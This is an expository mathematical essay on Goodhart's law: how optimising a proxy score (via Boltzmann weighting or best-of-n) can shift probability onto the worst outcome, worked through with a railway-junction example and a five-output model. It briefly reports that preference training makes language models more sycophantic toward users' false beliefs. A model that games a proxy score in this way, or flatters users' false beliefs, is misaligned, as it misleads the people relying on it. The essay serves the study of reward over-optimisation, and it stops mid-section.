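# Optimising a proxy over a bounded set of outcomes, and when probability ends up on the worst one

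## True value, proxies and bounded sets of outcomes

A proxy is a quantity that people optimise in place of the thing they care about, usually because that thing is too complicated to measure or write down. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Pursuing a proxy mildly often helps, since the proxy and the real goal tend to rise together, but pursuing it hard can lead to outcomes where they no longer do. The outcome with the best proxy score can even be the worst one available. Whether this happens depends a good deal on which outcomes are available.

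### States, true value and the proxy

A state, or outcome, is one way the world or a system's output could turn out. The feasible set X contains every state that someone could bring about given their resources and physical limits. The true value function f gives each state x in X a number f(x) for how good that state is by the standard people care about. The proxy g also gives each state a number, and the optimiser works on g rather than f.

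The model assumes that a true value function f exists, but nobody needs to be able to write it down. If they could, they would have little use for the proxy g. That f exists is a real assumption, though a weaker one than it looks. As Neth points out, decision theorists normally treat two utility functions as equivalent if multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant turns one into the other, since this doesn't change the ranking of states or of averages.

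Test scores can serve as a proxy for education. A state x is a full description of what the pupils in a school system know and can do. The true value f(x) is how well educated they are, and the proxy g(x) is their average exam mark. Teaching fractions well raises both, but drilling pupils on the format of last year's exam questions raises g and may raise f very little.

American data show a gap of this kind. In the 1990s, Texas used a state exam to evaluate schools and teachers, while the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tested samples of pupils with almost nothing at stake. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compares fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. Scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state exam, depending on the group of pupils, but by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and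 Min, 2026) makes a much wider comparison, covering 2009 to 2024. State exam trends exceeded NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, yet the correlation between them was 0.74 to 0.83.

NAEP is also a proxy, and some of the gap may exist because the two tests cover different material. The exam scores overstated progress but still carried plenty of information, and in Texas reading improved on both tests. Overstating progress is a milder failure than true value falling, let alone falling to its lowest point.

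### A railway junction

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a much smaller example of the severe failure. Two trains approach a junction where an automated agent controls two switches. Each train either goes straight or turns, so X has four states. People want both trains to go straight. A needless turn delays the train, and if both trains turn they crash.

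| State | What happens | True value f | Proxy g |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ab | Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ba | Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| bb | Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The scale runs from 0 for the worst imaginable state to 1 for the best. The proxy exactly matches the true value in three of the four states, but the fourth, the crash, has the highest proxy score.

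The proxy's error becomes disastrous once it gives the worst state a higher score than all the others, and even a large error may not do that. If the proxy scored the crash at 0.8 instead of 1.0, the error would still be large, but aa would have the top score at 0.9, and an agent that always picked the top-scoring state would send both trains straight on.

### When a best and a worst state exist

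With four states, one can find the highest and lowest values by reading down the column. An infinite set may lack a highest or lowest value, and two properties of the set affect whether it has them.

A set is bounded if it fits inside a box of finite size. It is closed if it includes its own edge, meaning that if a sequence of points in the set converges to a limit, that limit is also in the set. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function (one without jumps) on a non-empty, closed and bounded set in ordinary n-dimensional space reaches a highest and a lowest value at points in the set.

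The reasoning is short. Pick a sequence of states whose values climb towards the smallest number that no state's value exceeds. Because the set is bounded, the sequence cannot run off to infinity, so some part of it must close in on a single point. Because the set is closed, that point is feasible. Because the function is continuous, its value there is the limit of the climbing values, so the point attains the maximum. The same argument run downwards gives the minimum. (A preliminary step of the same kind rules out values that climb for ever.)

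A good test case is Neth's example, in which a state is a pair of numbers, x for happiness and y for beauty, with true value f = x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Neither x nor y can be negative. The set of possible states is closed and bounded. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64, and the worst has both at zero.

If "at most 20" becomes "less than 20", and x and y must be strictly above zero, the set is still bounded but is now open, meaning it contains none of its boundary points. It includes states with true value 6.6, 6.63 and 6.639, but it has no best state, because another state is always slightly better. It has no worst state either, because true values can get closer and closer to zero without reaching it.

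If we put the edge back and instead remove the floors under x and y, the set is closed but unbounded. It still has a best state, because the resource limit still holds, but it no longer has a worst one. With x at zero, the true value is −100 when y is −100 and −1,000 when y is −1,000, and the resource limit does not stop y from falling further.

The failure on the unbounded set is more serious than the one on the open set. On the open set, one can still come as close as one likes to the missing best and worst values, so little changes in practice. Mathematicians call these limits the supremum and infimum, and can state most results in terms of them. On the unbounded set, states can get worse without limit, so it makes no sense to ask whether an optimiser ends up at the worst one. If the set is closed and bounded and f is continuous, a worst state exists and the question makes sense.

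A bounded set of outcomes is a fair first description of a physical world with limits. For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues use X = [0,1]^n, the set of all lists of n numbers between 0 and 1 inclusive. Such a list can record the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a closed container, with three numbers for each atom. This leaves out how fast the atoms are moving, among much else, but it captures the idea that a finite amount of matter in a finite space has a bounded set of possible arrangements, even if that set is infinite.

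### Goodhart's law

The problem with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

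In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account published without a byline on a central banking blog, Goodhart recalls observing at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited evidence and no deeper theory to support it.

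The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before. The subject has shifted slightly from Goodhart's statistical relationship between two quantities to whether a measure is any good. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort such failures into several kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and also note that later readers interpreted the original more broadly.

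As a warning, either sentence does its job. As a prediction, each leaves out most of what one would want to know.

Neither shows how hard someone has to optimise before the trouble starts. This matters because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and then break under strong optimisation with little or no warning. For particular models, we can calculate how much distortion a given amount of pressure produces. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a formula that scores people, such as applicants for credit, who can alter their own data at a cost. In the simplest version, altering an input by an amount a costs ca²/2, where c sets how steeply the cost rises. If the formula puts weight β on that input, each applicant shifts it by β/c in the direction that helps, and the score rises by β²/c without any change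 in the person. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the inflation in this model.

Whether a proxy is dangerous depends on the set of states X as well as on g. Suppose an engineer fits a lock at the railway junction that physically prevents both switches from turning at once, which removes the state bb from X. The proxy still assigns an absurd value to crashes, but it agrees perfectly with true value on the three remaining states, so no amount of optimisation will do any harm.

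Strathern's sentence, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure", covers both a measure that becomes useless and one that leads to ruin. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separate a weak law, where over-optimising does nothing for the true goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) later described the end point more exactly. As the proxy score rises, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum under the strong version, but stays some way below its maximum under the weak one.

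### Probability, expectation and KL divergence

An optimiser may only make some states more likely than before, so an account of how hard it optimises has to cover partial success. A probability distribution can describe this by giving every state a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. (On a continuous set, regions have probabilities and integrals replace sums.) The starting distribution, p, describes how likely each state is before any optimisation. At the junction, suppose p gives each of the four states a probability of 1/4.

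The expectation of a function is its average over the states, weighted by their probabilities. Under p, the expected true value is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.0)/4 = 0.5, and the expected proxy score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75. If an optimiser changes the distribution to q, which gives the crash a probability of 0.7 and each other state 0.1, the expected proxy score rises to 0.9 while the expected true value falls to 0.2.

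How far has the distribution moved? The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(q‖p) = the sum over all states x of q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

KL divergence is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each state's new probability divided by its old one. At the junction this gives 0.7 × ln(2.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.4), or about 0.45 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the result (here to about 0.43), so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

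If the optimiser goes further and puts all the probability on the crash, the divergence is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. This is exactly two bits, because picking one state out of four takes two yes-or-no choices. Putting all the probability on aa, the best state, also gives ln 4. KL divergence measures how much the optimiser has changed the probabilities, not whether the change was good. It does depend on how likely the chosen state was at the start. If the crash had started with a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence from moving all the probability there would be ln 1000, about 6.9 nats.

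Cross and colleagues write k for optimising power and place three conditions on an optimiser. At k = 0 the distribution is still p, which must give every part of X nonzero probability. The expected proxy score never falls as k grows. For any score below the highest, the probability of landing on a state that beats that score tends to 1 as k grows without limit. Boltzmann weighting, which multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k g(x)) and then rescales, meets these conditions, as does jumping straight to a single top-scoring state.

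None of these conditions involves true value. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives expected true value to its lowest feasible level, whatever the optimiser and the starting distribution. They call it η-catastrophic, or partly catastrophic, if expected true value ends at or below some stated level η. The junction proxy is catastrophic because its only top-scoring state is the crash. For other proxies on larger sets, one has to work out which outcomes the probability moves to as optimisation increases, and how much true value those outcomes have.

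## How Boltzmann weighting concentrates probability on the highest-scoring states

Boltzmann weighting turns the starting distribution p into

p_k(x) = p(x) exp(k g(x)) / Z(k), where Z(k) = the sum over all states y of p(y) exp(k g(y)).

Dividing by Z(k) makes the probabilities add up to one. On a continuous set, p is a density. The name "Boltzmann weighting" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability of finding a system in a state with energy −g at temperature 1/k. Raising k is like cooling the system, which then settles into its lowest-energy states.

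The probabilities depend only on differences in score. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling k, so a value of k means little unless the scale of the scores is known.

### Where the formula comes from

The exponential may look arbitrary, since many other increasing functions would also shift probability towards high scores. It comes out of a particular trade-off. Suppose an optimiser can choose any distribution q, and chooses the one that maximises

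E_q[g] − (1/k) D(q‖p),

which is the expected proxy score under q minus a charge for moving away from the starting distribution. When k is small the charge is heavy and q stays close to p.

To find the best q, compare it with p_k. The logarithm of p_k(x) is ln p(x) + k g(x) − ln Z(k). Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

D(q‖p_k) = D(q‖p) − k E_q[g] + ln Z(k),

and rearranging gives

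E_q[g] − (1/k) D(q‖p) = (1/k) ln Z(k) − (1/k) D(q‖p_k).

The left side is the quantity to maximise. On the right, the first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals p_k. So p_k is the unique best choice.

*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces this result back to at least the 1950s, although it is usually named after Donsker and Varadhan, who published a general version in 1976. Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *A variational framework for modal estimation*, use the version with a uniform starting distribution to find the peaks of an unknown function.

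Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that Boltzmann weighting, with a suitable k, also gives the highest expected score the optimiser can reach if it may move at most a fixed KL divergence from p. At the railway junction, the distribution with 0.7 on the crash and 0.1 on each other state had an expected score of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.45 nats. Boltzmann weighting with k at about 6.4 has the same divergence but an expected score of about 0.94. It puts less probability on the crash (0.59) and much more (0.31) on aa, the state with the second-highest score.

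### The expected score rises at a rate equal to its variance

Write E_k[g] for the expected score under p_k. Differentiating the formula with respect to k gives

dp_k(x)/dk = p_k(x) (g(x) − E_k[g]).

A state gains probability while its score is above the current average and loses it once the average has overtaken it. Multiplying both sides by g(x) and adding up over the states gives

dE_k[g]/dk = E_k[g²] − (E_k[g])²,

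which is the variance of the score under p_k. A variance is never negative, so the expected score never falls as k grows. It stays still only if all the probability is on states with equal scores.

Here is the junction from a uniform start.

| k | aa (score 0.9) | ab (0.7) | ba (0.4) | bb, the crash (1.0) | Expected score | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 |
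| 1 | 0.283 | 0.232 | 0.172 | 0.313 | 0.799 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.704 | 0.963 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.35 |

The variance of the score falls from 0.0525 at the start to about 0.005 at k = 10, so an extra unit of k then raises the expected score by only about a tenth as much. The probability of aa rises to a peak of about 0.325 when k is near 4.1, then falls. The average score reaches 0.9 at that peak, and after that only the crash scores above average.

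### The limit

On a finite set, it is enough to compare a state x with a top-scoring state x*:

p_k(x)/p_k(x*) = (p(x)/p(x*)) exp(−k (g(x*) − g(x))).

If x scores lower than x*, this ratio shrinks to zero as k grows, however much more likely x was at the start, and it shrinks faster when the gap in scores is larger. At the junction, the next-highest-scoring state scores 0.1 less than the crash, and the crash reaches a probability of 0.99 at k ≈ 46. If the crash had started with a probability of one in a thousand, and the other three states had shared the rest equally, it would have reached 0.99 at k ≈ 104. In this case, a starting probability a few hundred times lower a little more than doubles the power needed, but the probability still ends up on the crash.

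On an infinite set there may be states with scores arbitrarily close to the top, so the argument needs a margin. Let M be the supremum of g and pick any ε > 0. States that score M − ε or less contribute at most exp(k(M − ε)) to Z(k) in total. States that score above M − ε/2 contribute at least exp(k(M − ε/2)) times their starting probability. Dividing one by the other,

probability of scoring M − ε or less ≤ exp(−kε/2) / p[g > M − ε/2].

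The right side tends to zero as k grows, provided that the states within ε/2 of the top had some starting probability. The probability of falling short of the top by any fixed margin therefore tends to zero too. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, proves a version of this that doesn't require g to be continuous, which matters below.

The result so far is about scores. For the probability to gather at a single state, g must have only one maximiser. This condition is also sufficient if X is closed and bounded and g is continuous, because g then stays below M by some fixed margin outside any small ball around the maximiser, so the probability there goes to zero.

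### When several states tie

On a finite set, two states tied for the top score keep the ratio of probabilities they started with, because their exponential factors cancel. If aa also scored 1.0, a uniform start would lead to half the probability on aa and half on the crash.

On a continuous set, each single point has probability zero and what counts is how much room there is near each peak. Laplace's method, a standard way of approximating integrals of exp(k g), measures this room. Near a smooth peak x_i in the interior of X, the score is roughly M − ½(x − x_i)ᵀH_i(x − x_i), where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of −g and describes how sharply the peak curves in each direction. With that replacement the integral around the peak becomes a Gaussian one, and it comes to

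p(x_i) exp(kM) (2π/k)^(n/2) det(H_i)^(−1/2).

The middle factors are the same for all peaks of equal height, so the limiting share of peak i is proportional to p(x_i) det(H_i)^(−1/2), the starting density divided by the square root of the determinant of the curvature matrix. At equal starting density, a flat peak gets a larger share than a sharp one because more states near it score almost as well as the top.

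This effect grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose two peaks have equal height and equal starting density, but one curves four times as sharply as the other in every direction. The flatter peak gets twice the probability of the sharper one in one dimension, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much in ten.

Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, extends these limits to cases where the top-scoring states can form curves or surfaces as well as isolated points. If they form several smooth pieces of different dimensions, all the probability in the limit falls on the pieces of highest dimension. For example, if the top-scoring states are a curve and an isolated point, the curve gets all the probability. Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, give the formula for an arbitrary smooth starting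 density, whose value at each point again multiplies the curvature term there.

These formulas require each peak to have nonzero curvature at its top. If a one-dimensional peak falls away like x⁴ instead of x², the region near its top narrows more slowly as k grows, so in the limit it takes all the probability from an ordinary peak of the same height. With irregular enough peaks, the split might never settle. Leplaideur and Mengue (2024), in *On the selection of subaction and measure for perturbed potentials*, describe failures of this kind in a related problem about infinite sequences of symbols. In such cases the expected score still converges to its maximum, but the division of probability among the highest-scoring states keeps changing. This is harmless unless some of those states are actually worse than others, for example if one of them is a crash.

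### How fast the score approaches its maximum

The derivative of ln Z(k) is E_k[g], and this gives a quick way to get the rates. Suppose the starting probability of the states within ε of the top shrinks like ε^a as ε goes to zero. Then for large k, Z(k) is roughly a constant times exp(kM) k^(−a). Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

E_k[g] ≈ M − a/k.

The shortfall in expected score is about a/k, so the question is what a is.

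At a smooth peak inside an n-dimensional set, the states within ε of the top fill a small ellipsoid with a width proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(n/2), so the shortfall is about n/(2k). At a corner of a box, where the score falls at a steady rate along every edge, the near-top region has a width proportional to ε and a volume proportional to εⁿ. The shortfall there is about n/k. (Both assume that the starting density is continuous and positive at the maximiser.)

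If the start is uniform, the set is convex and the score is concave, and so has no separate peaks, the shortfall is at most n/k for every k, not just large k. De Klerk and Laurent (2017) show this in *Comparison of Lasserre's measure-based bounds for polynomial optimization* by extending a result of Kalai and Vempala. The bound is nearly exact for the score g(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, where the shortfall is 1/k − 1/(e^k − 1). At k = 10 this is 0.09995, against a bound of 0.1.

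High-dimensional sets thus need a lot of optimising power. At a smooth peak, bringing the expected score within 0.01 of the maximum takes k ≈ 150 in three dimensions and k ≈ 15,000 in 300. The probability also closes in on the peak more slowly than the expected score approaches its maximum. Bras notes that the typical distance from an ordinary curved peak shrinks like 1/√k, so quartering the shortfall in expected score only halves the distance.

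KL divergence grows much more slowly than k. It equals k E_k[g] − ln Z(k), which is approximately a·ln k plus a constant under the approximations above. Halving the shortfall therefore raises the divergence by about a·ln 2 nats, which is about 2 nats at a corner in three dimensions and about 104 nats at a smooth peak in 300 dimensions. The divergence can grow without limit on a continuous set, but on a finite set with one top-scoring state it cannot exceed ln(1/p(x*)).

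The results above don't cover how long a real search would take to produce the distribution p_k. One method, Langevin dynamics, moves a point uphill while adding random noise, and its long-run distribution is Boltzmann. The point may spend a very long time on the wrong peak before noise carries it across the valley to a better one. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, estimate the running time of simulated annealing, which lowers the noise gradually, at about exp(E ln(1/δ)/ε). Here ε is the permitted shortfall, δ is the permitted chance of failure and E is slightly more than the height of the worst barrier. By that estimate, halving the permitted shortfall squares the running time. Their own method is much faster because it uses noise only to find the right peak and then climbs without it.

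### The general definition of an optimiser

Boltzmann weighting is only one way of favouring high scores, and a result about proxies would be less useful if it depended on this choice. Cross and colleagues therefore count any rule as an optimiser if it meets the three conditions from the previous section and one more: the expected score must tend to the supremum of g as k grows. (Call this the expectation condition.)

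The expectation condition resembles the earlier requirement that the probability of scoring above any M below the supremum tends to 1 (the probability condition), but a rule can meet the first and fail the second when scores have no upper limit. Suppose a rule puts probability 1/k on a state that scores k² and the rest on a state that scores zero. As k increases, the expected score, which is k, grows without limit, but the probability of getting the state that scores zero tends to 1.

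Scores with no lower limit cause the opposite problem. Cross and colleagues describe a rule that nearly always reaches a high-scoring state while its expected score falls indefinitely, but the requirement that the expected score never falls excludes that rule. A milder version, which puts probability 1/k on a state that scores −k and the rest on a state that scores the maximum, meets the requirement. As k grows, the chance of the bad outcome approaches zero, but the expected score stays about one point below the maximum.

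For bounded scores neither trick works. Let g_max and g_min be the supremum and infimum of g. If the probability of scoring above M tends to 1, the expected score is eventually at least as large as any number below M, because the remaining probability tends to zero and can do no worse than g_min. Since M can be as close to g_max as one likes, the expected score tends to g_max. In the other direction, each outcome that scores M or less pulls the average at least g_max − M below the top, so

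probability of scoring M or less ≤ (g_max − expected score) / (g_max − M).

If the expected score tends to g_max, the right side tends to zero. At the junction with k = 10, the probability of scoring 0.9 or less is 0.296, and the bound is 0.375.

### Scores that jump

Cross and colleagues write out the Boltzmann formula for finite sets, where it meets all four conditions as long as p gives every state some probability. It also meets them on a continuous set if g is continuous and bounded, because the states that score above M then form a non-empty open region, and p gives every such region positive probability.

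If g is discontinuous, Boltzmann weighting may fail the definition. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1 with a uniform starting distribution p, and let g(x) = x/2 everywhere except at x = 0.3, where g is 1. The supremum of g is 1, but the point 0.3 has a starting probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by exp(k), for every k. As k grows, the probability gathers near x = 1 and the expected score tends to 0.5. This happens even though p covers the whole interval, because that only guarantees positive probability for open regions, and a single point is not an open region.

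Boltzmann weighting always approaches the essential supremum, the highest level that g exceeds with positive starting probability. Bras proves the limit in this form, though for minima rather than maxima. The definition requires an optimiser to work for every measurable g, including functions with jumps, so on a continuous set Boltzmann weighting is strictly speaking not an optimiser. One can fix this by admitting only continuous scores or by replacing the supremum with the essential supremum. The problem doesn't affect Cross and colleagues' theorem for continuous worlds, because every value function in it is continuous.

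### Other ways to optimise

The simplest method is to put all the probability on a top-scoring state as soon as k is above zero. This meets the definition whenever a top-scoring state exists, and it would find the isolated point at 0.3. It ignores the starting distribution, so ties between top-scoring states have to be broken by the choice of rule. This makes it harder for a proxy to count as catastrophic, because it must be catastrophic for every optimiser. If a proxy's top-scoring states include one decent state, some optimiser will pick that state, so the proxy is not catastrophic.

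Another method keeps only the top-scoring fraction of the starting distribution p and rescales it. A post by the AI company OpenAI on the mathematics of proxies gives the resulting divergence from p as minus the natural logarithm of the kept subset's starting probability. Keeping the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At the junction, keeping the top half leaves aa and the crash with probability 0.5 each, for an expected score of 0.95 at 0.69 nats. Boltzmann weighting with k = 10 reaches 0.963 at only 0.66 nats, as expected, because it gives the highest expected score for a given divergence.

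Best-of-n draws n candidates independently from p and keeps the one with the highest score. (From here on, n is a number of draws and not of dimensions.) It is popular with language models because it needs no further training of the model. Let F(x) be the probability that one draw scores at most g(x), and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly less. All n draws score at most g(x) with probability F(x)ⁿ, so if no two states tie, best-of-n selects x with probability

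F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and use it to show that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from p. Many papers had stated the bound as an equality.

To derive the bound, suppose scores vary continuously, and replace each draw by its rank u, the fraction of the starting distribution that scores below it. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from uniform is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹), which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. When X is finite, ranges of ranks correspond to the same state, and this formula is an upper bound because merging outcomes cannot increase KL divergence. Mroueh extends the bound beyond finite sets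 by a similar route and shows that it is exact when each state has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

The formula can greatly overestimate the true divergence. In an example from Beirami and colleagues with two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n is small enough that the same state is unlikely to come up twice. At the junction, best-of-4 selects the crash with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 0.68. Its divergence is 0.59 nats, compared with the formula's upper bound of 0.64, and its expected score is 0.9547. Boltzmann weighting with the same divergence has nearly the same expected score, 0.9550.

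Mroueh also bounds the divergence between best-of-n and Boltzmann weighting for scores between −B and B. The bound contains a factor of exp(2Bk) − 1, which grows faster than the rest of the expression shrinks, so it is informative only when optimisation is weak.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas Boltzmann weighting also uses the size of the gaps between them. Raising the crash's score from 1 to 5 would leave best-of-n unchanged but make Boltzmann weighting reach the crash at a much lower k. Suppose a top-scoring region has a starting probability of one in a million and everything else scores exactly 0.1 less. Boltzmann weighting gives that region half the probability at k ≈ 138, but best-of-n needs about 693,000 draws to do the same. Optimising hard with best-of-n takes many draws because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. According to OpenAI, reaching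 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws.

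## Why true value can rise before it falls

The expected proxy score can only rise as k grows, but expected true value can rise or fall, depending on how f and g vary together among the states likely at that k.

### The covariance formula

Under Boltzmann weighting, each state's probability changes at the rate p_k(x)(g(x) − E_k[g]). Multiplying this by f(x) and adding up over the states gives

dE_k[f]/dk = E_k[f g] − E_k[f] E_k[g].

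The right side is the covariance of f and g under p_k. It is positive when states that score above the current average also tend to be better than average, and negative when they tend to be worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and use it to explain why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences.

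Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so optimising a proxy that correlates positively with true value at the start helps at first. But the correlation depends on the distribution as well as on f and g. Boltzmann weighting multiplies the probability of all states with the same score by the same factor, so it changes how common each score is but not the average true value among states with that score. As k grows, low-scoring states become very rare, and the correlation comes to depend only on how f varies among high-scoring states. If a school system's average mark is 70 rather than 40, its pupils are probably much better educated, but the difference between 97 and 99 may have more to do with how much they drilled last year's questions.

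### A junction where crashes start out rare

Suppose the crash at the railway junction starts with a probability of 0.01 and each of the other three states with 0.33. Each state keeps its earlier true value and proxy score. The two differ only for the crash, which has a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 1.

| k | Probability of the crash | Expected proxy score | Expected true value | Covariance of f and g | Correlation of f and g |
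|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.040 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.827 | 0.794 | 0.013 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.060 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.180 | 0.915 | 0.735 | −0.013 | −0.82 |
| 35 | 0.501 | 0.950 | 0.449 | −0.023 | −1.00 |
| 50 | 0.818 | 0.982 | 0.164 | −0.013 | −1.00 |

At the start the proxy looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.89 with true value. Most of the probability that moves early on goes from ab and ba, where one train turns needlessly, to aa, where both go straight. By k = 9, ab and ba together hold only 14% of the probability, down from 66%, so moving the rest would add little value. Meanwhile the probability of a crash has grown to 6%, and the loss from its continued growth now cancels the remaining gains.

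Expected true value peaks at about k = 9, well before the crash is likely. The best state, aa, keeps gaining probability until about k = 14, when the average score reaches 0.9, so expected true value starts to fall while aa is still becoming more likely.

### When a rare bad region takes over

Suppose a good region has starting probability a and every state in it has the same score. A bad region has a smaller starting probability v, and its states all score higher by a margin D. Boltzmann weighting changes the ratio of their probabilities to

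(v/a) exp(kD).

The regions are equally likely when this ratio is 1, which gives

k = ln(a/v)/D.

At the junction, a is 0.33, v is 0.01 and D is 0.1, so the crash overtakes aa at k = ln(33)/0.1, or about 35. If the bad region's margin is at least D, the bad region overtakes aa at this value of k or a smaller one.

Best-of-n has to draw a state from the bad region before it can select one. The chance of drawing at least one in n draws is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, which is about 63% when n = 1/v. At the junction, expected true value under best-of-n peaks at 0.83 with six draws and falls to 0.45 with 69. Moving all the probability into the bad region requires a KL divergence of ln(1/v), which is 4.6 nats for the crash.

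Making the bad region ten times rarer therefore adds 2.3/D to the k at which it takes over and 2.3 nats to the divergence, but it multiplies the number of draws best-of-n needs by ten. The difference is enormous in high dimensions. For example, a cube with 300 dimensions can record the positions of 100 atoms. With a uniform start, a bad region that covers a tenth of the range in each dimension has probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. If the rest of the cube is good and scores 0.1 less, the bad region takes over at k ≈ 6,900, and the full move has a divergence of about 691 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10³⁰⁰ draws, so in practice it would never find the region.

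The changeover is also abrupt. k must rise by 2 ln(99)/D for the bad region's share to go from 1% to 99%, which is about 92 here and does not depend on v. That is a large change at the junction but an increase of only 1.3% in the 300-dimensional cube.

Real peaks are usually curved, so the probability around a good peak also becomes more concentrated as k grows. Suppose a bad peak is 100 times narrower than a good one in each of d dimensions, with equal starting density. By Laplace's method, the bad peak holds more probability than the good one once k exceeds d ln(100)/D, which is about 13,800 for d = 300 and D = 0.1. At that point the average score around the good peak is only about 0.011 below its top, so the optimiser has nearly finished climbing the good peak before the probability moves to the bad one.

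A very small v protects strongly against methods that only choose among samples, but less against methods that change the distribution directly. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that updating a model's weights can make previously extremely unlikely behaviour practically accessible. The Boltzmann formula doesn't determine how quickly a real training run would find such a small region.

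### Five outputs and two misplaced errors

Wahi also works through an exact example with five possible outputs and two proxies, calculating every probability without running a language model.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
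| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Expected true value starts at 0.3085. Both proxies have a largest error of 0.9, but A's occurs on the rarest output and B's on the most common one.

Under proxy A, Boltzmann weighting raises expected true value to about 0.666 near k = 6, then lowers it to 0.398 at k = 20, where Wahi stops. According to the crossover formula, output 4 becomes more probable than output 3, the best one, at k ≈ 12.7, and output 5 becomes more probable than output 4 at k ≈ 24.3. As k increases further, expected true value approaches 0.1.

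Best-of-n peaks slightly higher than Boltzmann weighting, at about 0.680 with eight draws. By 87 draws it is worse than not optimising at all, and by 4,096, the largest number in the example, it has fallen almost to 0.1. Its lower end point doesn't make it the more dangerous method, because both methods have the same limit and the calculation for Boltzmann weighting stops further from it.

Under proxy B, the covariance is already −0.028 at the start, and expected true value falls from the outset under both methods as they put more probability on output 1. With best-of-n, three draws are enough to lower it to about 0.097, roughly the value that Boltzmann weighting reaches at k = 20. Output 3 scores only 0.05 less than output 1, so Boltzmann weighting needs a large k to separate them, whereas the size of the gap doesn't affect best-of-n.

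Wahi includes a more restricted method as a stand-in for editing a prompt. It can shift the distribution only a limited distance along one fixed direction. With proxy A it ends at a true value of 0.603, because it cannot put all the probability on output 5, but with proxy B it ends at about 0.042. The restriction helps against an error far from the starting distribution, but does little when the error is on an output the model already produces half the time.

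### The other possible paths

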